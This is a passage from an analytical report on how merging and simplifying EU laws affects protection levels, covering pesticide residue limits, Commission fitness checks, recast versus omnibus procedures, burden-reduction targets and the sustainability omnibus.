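In 2007, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) screened more than 62,000 proposed limits for 236 substances, using diets from across Europe and allowing for children. It found that 92 of the substances were unlikely to pose a risk, but it could not rule one out for the other 144. Long-term exposure was a concern for 110 substances and short-term exposure for 109, so about 75 raised both concerns. EFSA made the screening deliberately cautious because it had little data beyond the national limits, and a limit that failed was not necessarily unsafe. The Commission says it built EFSA's recommendations into the final list, according to AgroPages' *Green groups go to court over EU MRLs*.

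Austria's limits had been strict, and most of the changes raised them. Reuter (2008), in *Vergleich der in Anhang III der Verordnung 149/2008 gelisteten EU-Höchstmengen (TMRLs)*, compared the old and new limits for 171 pesticides on the 20 fruits and vegetables that Austrians ate most. For 111 of the pesticides (65%), at least one limit rose and none fell. For 7 (4%), limits only fell. Another 25 had changes in both directions, and 28 had none. The counts of individual limits in Reuter's annex add up to roughly 1,100 increases and 160 reductions. For most of the pesticides with increases, the largest was at least fivefold, and the largest overall was a thousandfold. Reuter, a toxicologist, had also worked for Greenpeace, but anyone can check the comparison against the two published lists.

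The available count for Germany covers an earlier stage. Greenpeace found that 293 (73%) of the 404 changes to German limits between 2004 and 2006 were increases. *Bergen die neuen europäischen Pestizidregelungen erhöhte Risiken für die Verbraucher* (Herrmann, 2009), a talk by a scientist at Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment, quotes these figures and explains why they can mislead.

Importers could apply to sell produce that exceeded some of Germany's strict limits, and the authority had to grant permission if it found no danger to health. Germany's limit for the fungicide tebuconazole on lettuce was 0.05 milligrams per kilogram, but one such permission allowed imports with 5 milligrams. Spain did not defend the higher figure when the EU drew up its list, so 0.05 became the limit across the EU. A table like Reuter's would count this as no change, yet the amount legally allowed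 on a lettuce in a German shop fell sharply. The tebuconazole limit for apples doubled from 0.5 to 1 milligram per kilogram because Italian growers needed the higher level.

The same example shows how countries with laxer rules could gain protection. If a country already had the highest limit for a pesticide, the merger could lower that limit or leave it unchanged, but not raise it. Many countries had also lacked limits for some foods, and the regulation filled these gaps with a default of 0.01 milligrams per kilogram, which applies wherever the EU has set no specific limit. Coverage therefore improved almost everywhere. Checks also became broader, because EFSA tests each limit against the diets of many countries. A limit that is safe for Germans can be lowered because people elsewhere eat more of the food.

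Herrmann also argues that the higher limits do not affect residues in German produce. German farmers must still follow the doses and waiting times in Germany's own authorisation for each pesticide, whatever the EU limit allows. This is a good reply for apples grown in Germany, but for imports it depends on the old permissions, which covered particular pesticides and foods. Where no permission existed, the new limits opened the German market to produce that the old limits had kept out.

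The safety of the new limits was disputed separately. Neumeister calculated that about 570 of some 170,000 EU limits would let a child exceed the safe dose for a single day, and that 94 would exceed the safe daily intake over a lifetime. Fewer than 1% of all limits failed, but 8–9% of those for apples, pears and grapes did. About half of the failing limits were on the new list, but the EU had harmonised the rest years earlier, so the 2008 merger did not create the whole problem.

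Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) replied within a month that the report contained no reliable findings, according to its *Veröffentlichungen über unsichere Höchstmengen von Pestizidrückständen in Lebensmitteln* (2009). Herrmann traces the difference to method. Campaigners assumed that food contained as much pesticide as the law allowed, while authorities used the highest residue in field trials and could allow for what peeling or cooking removes. Only the authorities had access to those data at the time. EFSA later recommended lower limits for several substances, and by June 2010 the EU had reduced some of them. PAN Germany and Greenpeace (2010) welcomed the cuts but said they came years too late and covered only a small part of the problem. The regulation had called for a review of the older limits within a year, but EFSA was still publishing such reviews more than ten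 years later.

Authorities analyse more than 80,000 food samples a year and find high compliance, according to EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2020)208* (2020). These compliance rates cannot show how much exposure changed, because raising a limit automatically raises compliance. An apple with 0.8 milligrams of tebuconazole per kilogram would have exceeded the German limit in August 2008 but met the EU limit in September. Measuring the change in exposure would require comparing the amounts found in the same foods before and after the limits changed.

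### Testing the hypothesis

The consumer directive comes closest to a controlled comparison, because one proposal with one motive covered several rights, and states kept the freedom to set stricter rules on only some of them. Britain and Ireland kept their refund rules because the directive allowed stricter rules on refunds, but Germany lost its rule on return costs because the directive didn't allow them there. This is good evidence that full harmonisation can take protections away from people in strict countries. Full harmonisation also helped people in countries with short cancellation periods, who might otherwise have waited years for their own parliaments to extend them.

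Member states may set stricter rules than the Industrial Emissions Directive requires, and they could still do so if the environmental omnibus becomes law. Germany or Denmark could keep requiring a management system for each factory. But this freedom does not stop the EU from lowering its own minimum. If a government adopts only what the EU requires, its residents would lose all the protection the EU removes. Governments worried about their industry's costs have a reason to do this.

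The role of motive is harder to test. The factory merger was meant to repair weak permits, and it raised the level of protection. Full harmonisation can also raise protection, as when the EU tightened its medical-device rules in 2017 after a scandal over faulty breast implants. But lawmakers nearly always claim both motives. The factory merger was also supposed to reduce paperwork, and the pesticide merger was also supposed to make food safer. Anyone who sorts mergers by motive after seeing the results can therefore pick the motive that fits the theory.

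The starting point for the common level is easier to observe than motive, and it may explain more. For factories, regulators began with the emissions of plants that use the best techniques. For pesticides, they began with the most permissive national limit and relied on EFSA to catch the dangerous ones. Three mergers are too few to separate the effect of the starting point from that of motive, but the starting point usually appears in the draft law, before anyone knows the outcome.

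EU states can do little to make up for a weak common rule on AI in machinery. The Machinery Regulation bars them from blocking compliant machines, and the AI Act generally bars them from adding their own restrictions on the systems it covers, except for rules that favour workers. The Commission's delegated act will therefore set the standard for every factory camera sold in the EU. It starts from the AI Act's high-risk requirements, which are more demanding than the starting point for pesticides, but the Commission will decide which of those requirements are relevant to machinery.

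## What fitness checks have decided about merging laws

Before the Commission proposes to merge laws, it is supposed to find out how well they work, usually through a fitness check. Legislators merged two air-quality laws after such a check and tightened the limits. The laws on nature protection and on consulting workers also went through fitness checks and remain separate. A check of consumer law led to a proposal in November 2026, and Parliament and the Council have yet to take a position on it.

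### How a fitness check runs and where pressure enters

The procedure rests on the European Commission's *Better Regulation Guidelines* (2021), an internal rulebook that the Commission has been revising in 2026. A check usually has six steps:

1. The department in charge publishes a mandate, which names the laws and the questions to answer about them.
2. Consultants gather evidence from studies, official data and questionnaires.
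3. The Commission holds a public consultation, open to anyone.
4. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the quality of the Commission's evaluations, gives a positive or negative opinion on the draft.
5. The department publishes its findings as a staff working document.
6. The commissioners decide whether to propose a new law, issue guidance or do nothing.

Pressure to simplify can affect each step of a fitness check, starting with its purpose. The European Commission's *Commission work programme 2026* lists 20 evaluations meant to identify ways to simplify EU law, reduce costs and consolidate rules. Those aims give officials more reason to look for duplication than for gaps. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), thought the list was probably incomplete.

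The Regulatory Scrutiny Board can criticise a report but cannot stop it. The European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board opinions on evaluations and fitness checks* explains that after a negative opinion, the department decides whether to submit a revised version. The Centre for European Reform, a think tank, says the Board has a good reputation for holding the Commission to account, but argues that it needs more resources and independence.

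The Commission can also skip the evaluation. Its *General principles of better regulation* (2023) includes the principle "evaluate first", meaning that lessons from existing laws should shape new ones. In the European Environmental Bureau's *Green protection gutted*, a campaigner complains that the Commission decided to revise the EU's main water law without a proper evaluation.

The revised rulebook may make such shortcuts easier. Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues (2026) write in *By invitation only*, a report for the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU, that the Commission began the revision after the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found maladministration. They object that the new rules would let a single commissioner decide on exemptions from consultation. The European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body of employers,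 unions and civil-society groups, supports simpler rules but wants stronger evidence and clearer safeguards (*Better regulation does not mean deregulation*, 2026).

### Birds and habitats: a merger with little left to do

The Birds Directive of 1979 protects wild birds and sets conditions for hunting them. The Habitats Directive of 1992 covers more than 1,200 other species and subspecies and 231 types of habitat. The sites that states protect under the two laws form a network called Natura 2000.

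The Commission announced a fitness check of the Birds and Habitats Directives in October 2013 and published the mandate in February 2014, according to the European Commission's *Fitness Check of the EU Nature Legislation (Birds and Habitats Directives)* (2016). Later in 2014, Jean-Claude Juncker, the incoming Commission president, asked Karmenu Vella, the new environment commissioner, to assess the potential for merging the directives into a more modern law.

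The consultants sent 32 questions to four bodies in each of the 28 member states. Of the 28 conservation groups, 27 replied, but only 12 of the 28 private-sector bodies did. Visits to ten countries and meetings with European associations helped make up for the imbalance. The public consultation in 2015 drew more than 552,000 responses, many of them prompted by campaigns. Environmental groups ran the Nature Alert campaign, while Spanish hunters, German landowners and Belgian farmers ran their own. The total therefore reflects how well each side mobilised its supporters more than it reflects average opinion. The commissioners could also see from it that reopening the laws would be unpopular.

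The findings suggested that a merger would achieve little. Both directives have the same rules against damaging protected sites and the same safeguards for projects that might harm them. Their rules on protecting species differ in wording, but court rulings and Commission guidance had aligned how they were interpreted. The Birds Directive calls for reports every three years and the Habitats Directive every six, but states were already reporting on both in one cycle.

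Commission staff also looked at the overlap between the Habitats Directive and the EU's general law on environmental impact assessment. Suppose a developer wants to build a road through a protected wetland. The general assessment covers every effect on the environment, and the authority must take the results into account but may still approve a harmful road. The Habitats assessment covers only the wetland, and its result is binding. If the road would damage the site's integrity, it can go ahead only if there is no alternative, an overriding public interest justifies it, and the developer or the state compensates for the damage. Since 2014, EU law has provided for coordinated or joint procedures for the two assessments. This reduces paperwork without changing the binding test. Merging the two tests would mean choosing between a binding result and an advisory one.

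Commission staff blamed poor implementation for most of the failures. States had been slow to designate sites and often failed to put conservation measures in place. EU money covered only 9–19% of the network's needs from 2007 to 2013. Some national procedures were more complicated than the directives required. Authorities also often lacked basic data about sites, so developers had to collect it.

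The staff estimated the cost of running the network at no less than 5.8 billion euros a year and its benefits at 200 to 300 billion. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the benefits include services such as carbon storage and pollination, some of which the same land would probably provide without the directives. The staff acknowledged that they had no clear baseline for what would have happened without EU action.

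The Scrutiny Board discussed the draft in April 2016. The department then rewrote its conclusions and gave more weight to trade-offs between economic activity and nature protection. Publication was delayed, and the organisers of a planned conference cancelled it because they had no document to discuss. The Ecologist then published the conclusions of the consultants' 584-page study in *Leaked official report*. The consultants had judged the directives fit for purpose. In early December, the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament complained in its position paper *EU nature legislation* (2016) that the final result was still unpublished.

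On 7 December 2016 the Commission announced that it would neither rewrite nor weaken the nature directives and would draw up an action plan to implement them better, according to European Sources Online's *European Commission decides not to reopen EU nature legislation following 'fitness check'* (2016). The staff document is dated 16 December, so the public learned the decision before it could read the official evidence. In *REFIT Fitness check for the Nature Directives 2009/147 and 92/43*, the lawyer Kramer (2017) pointed out that the Commission had not approved the results as such, since they appeared only in a staff working document.

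That left a later Commission free to raise the question again. In December 2025 it announced a "stress test" of both directives, and on 12 May 2026 it opened a consultation, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches a public consultation on EU ‘Nature Directives’*. The consultation is part of the Commission's simplification programme, which aims to make the EU more competitive.

On 4 November 2026 the Commission put a review of the directives in its work programme for 2027. ClientEarth's *EU Commission threatens to dismantle EU nature laws despite opposition*, a press release from an environmental law group, says that preliminary results of the stress test again suggest that the problems lie in implementation rather than the legal text. ClientEarth campaigns against the review, and its coalition has collected 1.25 million signatures, so its account of unfinished results needs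 some caution. Spain and four other states want the Commission to finish the evaluation before suggesting any changes, according to Sandra M.G. (2026) in *España y otros cuatro países piden a Bruselas que no debilite las*. The Commission has so far announced a review, and its programme leaves open whether it will propose a new text.

### Workers' consultation: a merger that neither side wanted enough

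Three EU directives require employers to inform and consult workers' representatives. One applies when an employer plans mass redundancies, another applies when a business changes hands, and the third, from 2002, sets a general framework for larger workplaces. If a firm with 300 employees sells a plant and cuts 60 jobs, all three can apply within a few months.

The Commission published its fitness check of these laws in July 2013 and judged them broadly fit for purpose. Most of the problems it found were gaps. The directives left out seafarers, public administration and many people in small firms. Many workplaces had no representatives to consult, and some employers treated consultation as a formality. The directives also defined information and consultation differently, which was the best argument for merging them into a single text.

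In April 2015 the Commission asked European employers' organisations and trade unions whether it should merge the three directives. The EU treaties require the Commission to consult both groups twice before proposing social policy legislation, first on its general direction and then on its content. The unions insisted that a merger must not weaken any existing right. The employers saw little reason to reopen laws the Commission had just found adequate. The Commission never began the second consultation, so it could not propose a merged directive.

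The unions had reason to be careful. Employers must consult on mass redundancies with a view to reaching an agreement, but the 2002 directive requires them only to provide information about a firm's general economic situation. A single duty would have had to follow either the stronger rule or the weaker one, and unions could not know which the Council would prefer. Keeping three laws avoided that risk but left the gaps unfilled.

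The 2013 check identified public administration as a gap, but that finding did not oblige the Commission to close it. In December 2015, unions and employers in central government agreed on common consultation rights for staff and asked the Commission to turn the agreement into EU law. The Commission refused in 2018, and in 2021 the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that it was free to refuse.

### Air quality: one law, stricter limits and later deadlines

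The EU had two directives on outdoor air quality. One, from 2004, covered arsenic, cadmium, nickel, mercury and a group of carcinogens from burning fuel. The other, from 2008, covered the more common pollutants and had itself merged several older laws.

In its November 2019 fitness check, the Commission called the two air quality directives partly effective. Binding limits had helped to clean the air, but many states had exceeded them for years and acted too slowly. The EU's limits for some pollutants were also much laxer than the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended. Having two directives instead of one was a minor problem compared with these.

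The Commission proposed a single air quality directive in October 2022, and Parliament and the Council adopted it in October 2024. In 2030, the annual limit for fine particles, which can travel deep into the lungs, falls from 25 to 10 micrograms per cubic metre. The limit for nitrogen dioxide, which comes largely from traffic, falls from 40 to 20. The WHO's 2021 guidelines are stricter, at 5 for fine particles and 10 for nitrogen dioxide. The directive also gives people a right to compensation if their health suffers because authorities intentionally or negligently broke some of its rules.

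In exchange, states won several ways to delay:

- A state may postpone a limit until 2040 at the latest in places where geography, weather or pollution from abroad makes the 2030 date unachievable, or where compliance would require replacing a considerable share of home heating systems.
- It may postpone a limit until 2035 at the latest where its projections show that even effective measures will not be enough in time. A further extension of up to two years is possible.

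A state that wants a delay must draw up a roadmap for reaching the limit, and the Commission can object. Still, a city with 14 micrograms of fine particles in a valley full of coal stoves could lawfully stay above the new limit for ten years after 2030. The requirement is much stricter than before, but when it takes effect depends heavily on how many exceptions the Commission accepts.

The merger explains little of this gain. Legislators could have lowered the limits by amending the 2008 directive and leaving the 2004 one unchanged. They merged the two while revising them for another reason, and they started from health evidence when setting the new limits, whereas the pesticide merger started from the most permissive national figures.

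### Consumer law online: the Digital Fairness Act

In May 2022 the Commission began reviewing whether consumer law still worked online, according to *European Commission consults on the Digital Fairness Act*, a briefing by the law firm RPC. The review covered the Consumer Rights Directive of 2011, the Unfair Contract Terms Directive and the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which bans misleading and aggressive selling. The Commission published the results on 3 October 2024.

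The fitness check found the three laws sound in principle but too weak against newer practices. One example is the "dark pattern", a design that manipulates users, such as a false claim that a product is almost sold out. The European Parliament's *Digital Fairness Act* summarises the problems the Commission identified as insufficient enforcement, legal uncertainty, a growing risk that national rules will diverge, and too little incentive for traders to aim for high standards. *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth to tackle Big Tech* (Goutbeek, 2025) reports that Apple, Google and TikTok told a later consultation that existing law already covered these harms.

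The Commission sided mostly with those who wanted more law. On 11 November 2026 it proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would repeal the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, re-enact its substance as a regulation and add nearly twenty new duties, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The Consumer Rights Directive would remain a separate law. A simplification directive would amend it and the ePrivacy Directive, the EU's law on confidential electronic communications. Parliament and the Council can approve the new protections without accepting the cuts, because the cuts are in the simplification directive.

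The change from directive to regulation matters most for enforcement. The Commission wants to fine firms itself in cases that affect consumers across the EU, and it can enforce only rules that bind firms directly, as a regulation does. Its fines could reach 6% of a firm's worldwide turnover. Cases that national authorities pursue together would stay under the 2019 rule, which requires each country's maximum fine to be at least 4% of the firm's turnover in the countries concerned. If a firm had a worldwide turnover of 10 billion euros, with 1 billion from those countries, the Commission could fine it up to 600 million euros, while a national maximum could be as low as 40 million.

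The new ban would also apply to every trader with a website or app. The Digital Services Act bans manipulative design only on online platforms and exempts practices that consumer or data protection law already covers. A leaked draft contained a blacklist of ten designs, according to Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten manipulative online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026). The Commission could add to or modify the list by delegated act, whereas today only Parliament and the Council can amend the directive's list of banned practices. The EU could then respond faster to new manipulative designs, but a future Commission could also weaken an entry.

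Other duties concern particular markets. Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026) lists easier cancellation of digital subscriptions, access to human customer service and a ban on gambling-like features for minors. The Commission estimates that the full set of measures, including the new enforcement rules, could save consumers up to 13.7 billion euros a year. This estimate is for the proposal before any changes by Parliament and the Council.

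The proposal is narrower in places than the Commission's own analysis recommended. The preferred option in its impact assessment included a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities. The proposal instead bans advertising based on profiles of minors or on sensitive data such as health. The rule on minors applies only if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that someone is a minor, and traders do not have to collect extra data to find out, so a shop that never asks its customers' ages may escape the rule.

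In *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC supports the proposal. If legislators adopt it unchanged, it will apply 12 months after entering into force, which the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog considers a short time to redesign so many websites.

### What the four checks have in common

| Laws | Main fault in the Commission's findings | Result |
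|---|---|---|
| Nature | Missing conservation measures, money and data | No merger in 2016; a new review since 2025 |
| Workers' consultation | Gaps in coverage and weak practice in firms | Consultation on a merger in 2015, then nothing |
| Air quality | Slow action by states; limits laxer than health advice | One directive in 2024, with stricter limits |
| Consumer law online | Weak enforcement and new practices that the law handles poorly | Proposal in 2026 for a regulation with added duties |

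In the four fitness checks, the Commission mostly found that states or firms were not doing what the law already required. In the air-quality and consumer checks, it also found that the law required too little. It did not treat duplication as the main fault in any of the four. Merging laws does not by itself improve compliance or strengthen weak requirements.

There are two reasons to be wary of this pattern. The Commission evaluates laws that it proposed itself, so it is convenient to blame implementation, which is mostly the member states' job. Overlap may also cause some of the problems blamed on implementation. If an authority's few ecologists spend their time on two sets of forms, the duplication will look like poor implementation. Developers' complaints about slow and complicated permits in the nature check give this view some support. But Commission staff traced much of the complexity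 to national procedures, which merging the directives would not have removed.

The findings were also a poor guide to the decisions. The Commission judged both the nature laws and the consumer laws fundamentally sound, but it left the nature laws alone and proposed to rewrite the most general of the consumer laws. Depending on the law, commissioners also had to weigh half a million responses, resistance from employers or the demands of states with polluted cities, and the procedure did not require them to follow the evidence.

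Four cases are weak evidence for a general claim. This section includes them because someone proposed a merger or a rewrite, and all four concern laws with organised defenders, such as conservation groups and trade unions. Checks of technical rules that few people care about may well find more duplication and end in quiet repeals. Even a random sample of four would be weak evidence. If duplication were the main fault in half of all fitness checks, such a sample would still include none of those checks one time in 16. A better test would cover every fitness check, record its main finding before looking at what followed, and compare the level of protection before and after each merger.

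All four checks examined laws that had been in use for years. The AI Act's high-risk duties have no such record, so the Digital Fitness Check now under way cannot show whether firms and authorities will carry them out.

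## Which legal procedure is used, and what it allows to be reopened

When the Commission decides to merge or trim laws, its choice of legal procedure affects which provisions Parliament and the Council can rewrite. Codification cannot change the substance of a law. A recast lets them rewrite only the passages the Commission has marked as changed. An omnibus lets them rewrite any provision it amends, and in practice the negotiators can add others.

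### Codification, recast and omnibus

The European Parliament, Council and Commission's *Accelerated working method for official codification of legislative texts* (1994) defines codification as replacing existing acts with a single act that makes no substantive change. The three institutions agreed that this purpose is a "legal limit" on Parliament and the Council, so neither may alter the substance during the procedure. Their legal services check each proposal for substantive changes. The text moves quickly, with one committee examining it in Parliament and one working party in the Council. If the substance turns out to need changing, the Commission must propose the change. The Birds Directive was codified in 2009, after thirty years of amendments, and kept the same protections.

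In a recast, the Commission writes a new act that combines changed and unchanged provisions, and marks the changes. The institutions agreed on this method in 2001. Under Parliament's rules (European Parliament, 2024), members may normally amend only the parts that contain changes. A committee chair can allow other amendments if the internal logic of the text requires them or if they are inseparable from permitted ones. If the legal affairs committee finds a change that the Commission did not mark, it proposes that Parliament reject the text.

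No comparable agreement governs an omnibus. Legally, it is an ordinary amending act, and Parliament's general rule that an amendment must relate to the text allows a wide range of amendments.

| | Codification | Recast | Omnibus |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens to the old laws | One new act replaces them | One new act replaces them | They stay in force, with amendments |
| What legislators can change | Nothing of substance | The marked passages, with narrow exceptions | Whatever the proposal touches, and related provisions |
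| Who looks for hidden changes | The institutions' lawyers | The institutions' lawyers and Parliament's legal affairs committee | Nobody in particular |
| Example | Birds Directive, 2009 | Industrial Emissions Directive, 2010; air quality, 2024 | AI Omnibus, 2026 |

For example, the AI Act's duty to examine training data applies to the factory camera, but machinery law has no equivalent so far. A codification of the two laws would have to keep that duty intact. In a recast, it could be amended only if the Commission had marked it or if a marked change depended on it. In an omnibus, a negotiator could offer to drop it in exchange for something unrelated, such as a later date for small firms.

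The restrictions on a recast also limit people who want more protection, because they cannot reopen a limit they consider too lax unless the Commission has marked it for change. A recast can still change the level of protection. The factory and air-quality mergers were both recasts, and both raised it because the Commission had marked the relevant standards for change. Because of this marking, anyone can see from the first day which protections are at stake.

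In *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026), the European Commission promises to use codification and recasts more. It adds that this will work only if Parliament and the Council keep their commitment not to reopen other parts of a law. So far the Commission has mostly used omnibuses, proposing twelve between February 2025 and June 2026.

### Targets that count savings

Under its current programme, the European Commission wants to cut administrative burdens by at least 25% for all firms and 35% for small and medium-sized ones by the end of its term in 2029. The 25% target means removing 37.5 billion euros of recurring costs a year, which implies a starting total of about 150 billion.

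Officials usually estimate such costs by multiplying the hours a task takes by the hourly wage, the number of firms and the number of times a year each firm does it. Suppose firms file 3,000 incident reports a year, each taking 20 hours at 50 euros an hour. Abolishing the reports would save 3 million euros a year, and the full amount would count towards the target even if one of the reports would have led to the recall of a dangerous product. Commission staff can weigh such losses in the analysis that accompanies a proposal, but the target counts only savings, so removing a useful form counts as much as removing a useless one of the same length.

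The totals also include savings that nobody has made yet. *Simplification* (Bonini, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis put the savings from proposals made by mid-2026 at more than 18 billion euros a year. The Commission now says on its website that its initiatives "have resulted in" savings of over 22 billion euros up to the end of July. Yet Parliament and the Council had fully adopted only four of the twelve omnibuses by late November.

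Many firms are unimpressed for that reason. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) reports complaints that the drive is too slow, too costly and too complicated. *Tracking progress in the EU's simplification effort* (Lausberg, 2026) also found limited progress in practice, and asked the EU to speed up while safeguarding its policy objectives. Firms' disappointment gives the Commission a reason to go further, and it may be harder to find the remaining savings by cutting duplicate forms alone.

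The Commission also wants to favour complete harmonisation in single-market laws, so that member states cannot add their own requirements. As the 2011 consumer directive showed, people in countries with stricter rules can lose protections as a result.

### Earlier programmes: invoices, then frozen proposals

The EU has set itself a 25% target before. In 2001 the Commission aimed to cut the number of existing policies by a quarter by 2005. It failed, and blamed Parliament and the Council for giving too little support. In 2007 it aimed instead to cut administrative burdens by 25% by 2012. By its own estimate it succeeded, with adopted measures worth about 31 billion euros a year. More than half of that came from one change, which treated electronic invoices the same as paper ones for value-added tax. This was a potential saving that depended on firms switching to electronic invoices, but the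 change removed little protection.

The next programme, REFIT, began in December 2012. The Commission used it to stop new laws as well as trim old ones. In October 2013 it announced that it would not present planned proposals on muscle and joint disorders, tobacco smoke at work and carcinogens before its term ended, because it was still evaluating existing worker-safety law. It also declined to propose a law based on an agreement between hairdressers' unions and employers to prevent skin disease and strain injuries.

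The carcinogens proposal came back in 2016, covering 13 substances, and the Commission estimated that it would save 100,000 lives over 50 years, an average of 2,000 a year. Cancers take decades to develop, and the proposal might have looked different in 2013, so nobody can say exactly how much harm the three-year delay did. A count of administrative savings would not have included that harm.

Gravey and Jordan found in *Policy dismantling at EU level* that two of the nine active proposals withdrawn under REFIT were major environmental ones, on soil protection and on the public's access to the courts. A group of governments had blocked the soil proposal for years after it was made in 2006, so withdrawing it removed the prospect of protection more than any existing protection. The EU did not adopt a soil law until 2025. Parliament can protest against a withdrawal but has little power to stop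 one, since only the Commission can reintroduce the proposal.

REFIT mostly prevented protection from growing, whereas the present programme often amends newly passed laws. The AI Act was about 15 months old when the Commission proposed to change it.

### The sustainability omnibus

The first omnibus is the clearest example of one that lowers protection. In February 2025 the Commission proposed cutting back two laws. One, from 2022, requires companies to publish checked information about their effects on people and the environment. The other, from 2024, requires very large companies to look for human-rights abuses and environmental damage in their supply chains and act on what they find, which is called due diligence. The Council gave its final approval on 24 February 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Simplification of EU rules*.

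| Count | Before the omnibus | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage: reporting | About 50,000 companies | Only those with over 1,000 employees and over 450 million euros in turnover |
| Coverage: due diligence | Over 1,000 employees and 450 million euros in turnover | Over 5,000 employees and 1.5 billion euros in turnover |
| Requirement | Includes a plan for reducing the company's climate impact | No duty under the due-diligence law to adopt such a plan |
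| Timing of due diligence | From July 2027 | From July 2029 |
| Checking of reports | A basic audit, with a stricter one planned | A basic audit only |
| Enforcement of due diligence | Maximum fines of at least 5% of worldwide turnover; a common EU rule on liability to victims | Fines capped at 3%; liability left to national law |

Protection fell on all five counts. The Commission's original proposal would have released about 80% of companies from the reporting law, leaving some 10,000, and the final law sets a higher turnover threshold than the proposal did. By outside estimates, the due-diligence law will no longer cover roughly 70% of the companies it did. The remaining companies are the biggest and have the most influence over their suppliers, so the practical loss of protection is probably smaller than these figures suggest.

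It is hard to tell how much smaller, because the Commission made no full impact assessment. In the same package, it freed about 182,000 importers, or 90% of the total, from the obligations of the EU's carbon charge on imports. It could show that this removed almost no protection, because the remaining importers accounted for more than 99% of the emissions concerned. The Commission offered no comparable figure for the share of abuses or environmental damage that would still fall within the due-diligence law.

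### The Ombudsman's findings and the Commission's defence

Eight campaign groups complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, about how the Commission had prepared the changes to the due-diligence law. She examined their complaint together with two others, one on migrant smuggling and one on farm policy. In all three cases the Commission had called its proposals urgent and skipped the impact assessment and the public consultation.

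According to the European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's compliance with 'Better Regulation' rules* (2025), the complainants said that the document replacing the impact assessment mainly listed what business associations wanted and explained how the Commission had balanced those wishes against the law's aims. They also objected to the Commission relying on the original law's impact assessment, because it had supported a broad scope. They argued that the Commission needed new evidence if circumstances had changed enough to justify a much narrower law.

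The Commission replied that its rules on preparing legislation are not legally binding and allow exceptions for urgent cases, and that it had collected the relevant evidence and consulted those affected. It pointed to Europe's weak competitiveness and to the dates when firms would have to start complying.

The argument about dates is the better one, but it mainly justifies a postponement. The Commission had put the postponement in a separate proposal, which Parliament and the Council adopted on 14 April 2025, less than seven weeks after receiving it. Negotiations on the substance continued for another ten months, during which the Commission could have produced a fuller analysis. The Commission responds that splitting the work further would have lengthened the process and left companies uncertain.

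The European Ombudsman, Anjinho, found that the procedural shortcomings in the three cases together amounted to maladministration. The Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026) describes how the Commission's departments had less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the sustainability proposal, so environment and employment officials had to spot any lost protections in that time. The minimum is normally 48 hours, even for a fast-track consultation.

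Anjinho was also troubled that "urgency" had no definition, so the Commission's leaders could in principle declare anything urgent. In April 2026 the Commission published criteria: shocks or crises, the consequences of not acting, legal deadlines, and a "political context creating a need for urgent action". She considered the last too vague, since any political priority might satisfy it. She closed the cases on 23 June 2026, unable to tell whether the promised reforms would work, and will look again once the Commission has finished revising its rulebook.

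One of the Commission's promises is to publish its analysis of urgent proposals within three months. This would have made little difference to the fastest omnibus, the sustainability postponement. If the Commission had taken the full three months, the analysis would have appeared after the law had passed. In the farm case, the analysis did appear after the law had passed, seven months after adoption.

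The Commission also plans a lighter check for "targeted initiatives", which improve a law without significantly altering its policy objectives. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board would give recommendations on these instead of a positive or negative opinion. But an amendment can keep a law's objectives and still exempt most of the firms it covers. Depending on how the Commission applies the definition, some of the larger cuts could receive only the lighter check.

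### Has the EU lowered its own standards before?

The sustainability omnibus might be an exception. Gravey and Jordan (2016), in *Does the European Union have a reverse gear?*, tested how often calls for deregulation lead to weaker EU law. They compared successive versions of 19 environmental laws that governments or the Commission had openly targeted between 1992 and 2014, covering 47 reforms in all. For every instrument in a law, such as a pollution limit or a reporting duty, they recorded whether each reform had removed it, narrowed it, loosened it, added to it or left it alone.

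Sixteen of the 19 laws were weakened in some way, but weakening was less common overall than either strengthening or no change. Cuts were most frequent for whole instruments, where removals made up 12% of the outcomes. That rate was only 6% in the 18 reforms that did not follow an open call for cuts, which suggests that political pressure has some effect. Individual laws varied widely. The 2006 reform of the bathing-water law removed 26 instruments and added 10, while the rules on shipping waste lost 4 and gained 30 between 1984 and 2006.

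The method can overstate or understate how much a merger weakens protections. When one law replaces several, the method counts this as a cut in the number of laws, even if the new law keeps every standard. But it also gives a requirement to fill in a trivial form the same weight as a limit on a poison. It leaves out enforcement, as well as withdrawn proposals such as the soil law, because the sample contains only reformed laws.

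In a later article based on documents and 17 interviews, Gravey and Jordan examined why so little had been cut. They concluded that governments drew up lists of laws to cut in the 1990s but did little about them. Later attempts were more serious but either lacked enough support or met public opposition, as the review of the nature directives did. They warned that the Commission itself had begun to favour cuts, which would leave only Parliament and the greener governments to resist.

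Lenschow et al. (2020) also found resistance to outright dismantling and advised researchers to look for subtler changes in implementing measures and enforcement. For the AI Act, that means following the Commission's delegated acts and the supervisors' budgets as closely as the Act's text.

All this evidence predates the omnibuses and covers only environmental law, but it gives reason to expect that when the EU reopens a law under pressure to cut it, it usually trims some parts, strengthens others and keeps most. The sustainability omnibus was far more one-sided. The researchers thought two main conditions had protected older laws, a reluctant Commission and the difficulty of assembling a majority, and both were missing.

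### The legal floor

EU treaty law limits how far legislators can go, though not by much. Most laws on the single market, including the AI Omnibus, rest on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Under its third paragraph, the Commission must take "a high level of protection" as the base for proposals on health, safety, the environment and consumers, and consider new scientific facts. Parliament and the Council must "seek to achieve" the same objective within their powers.

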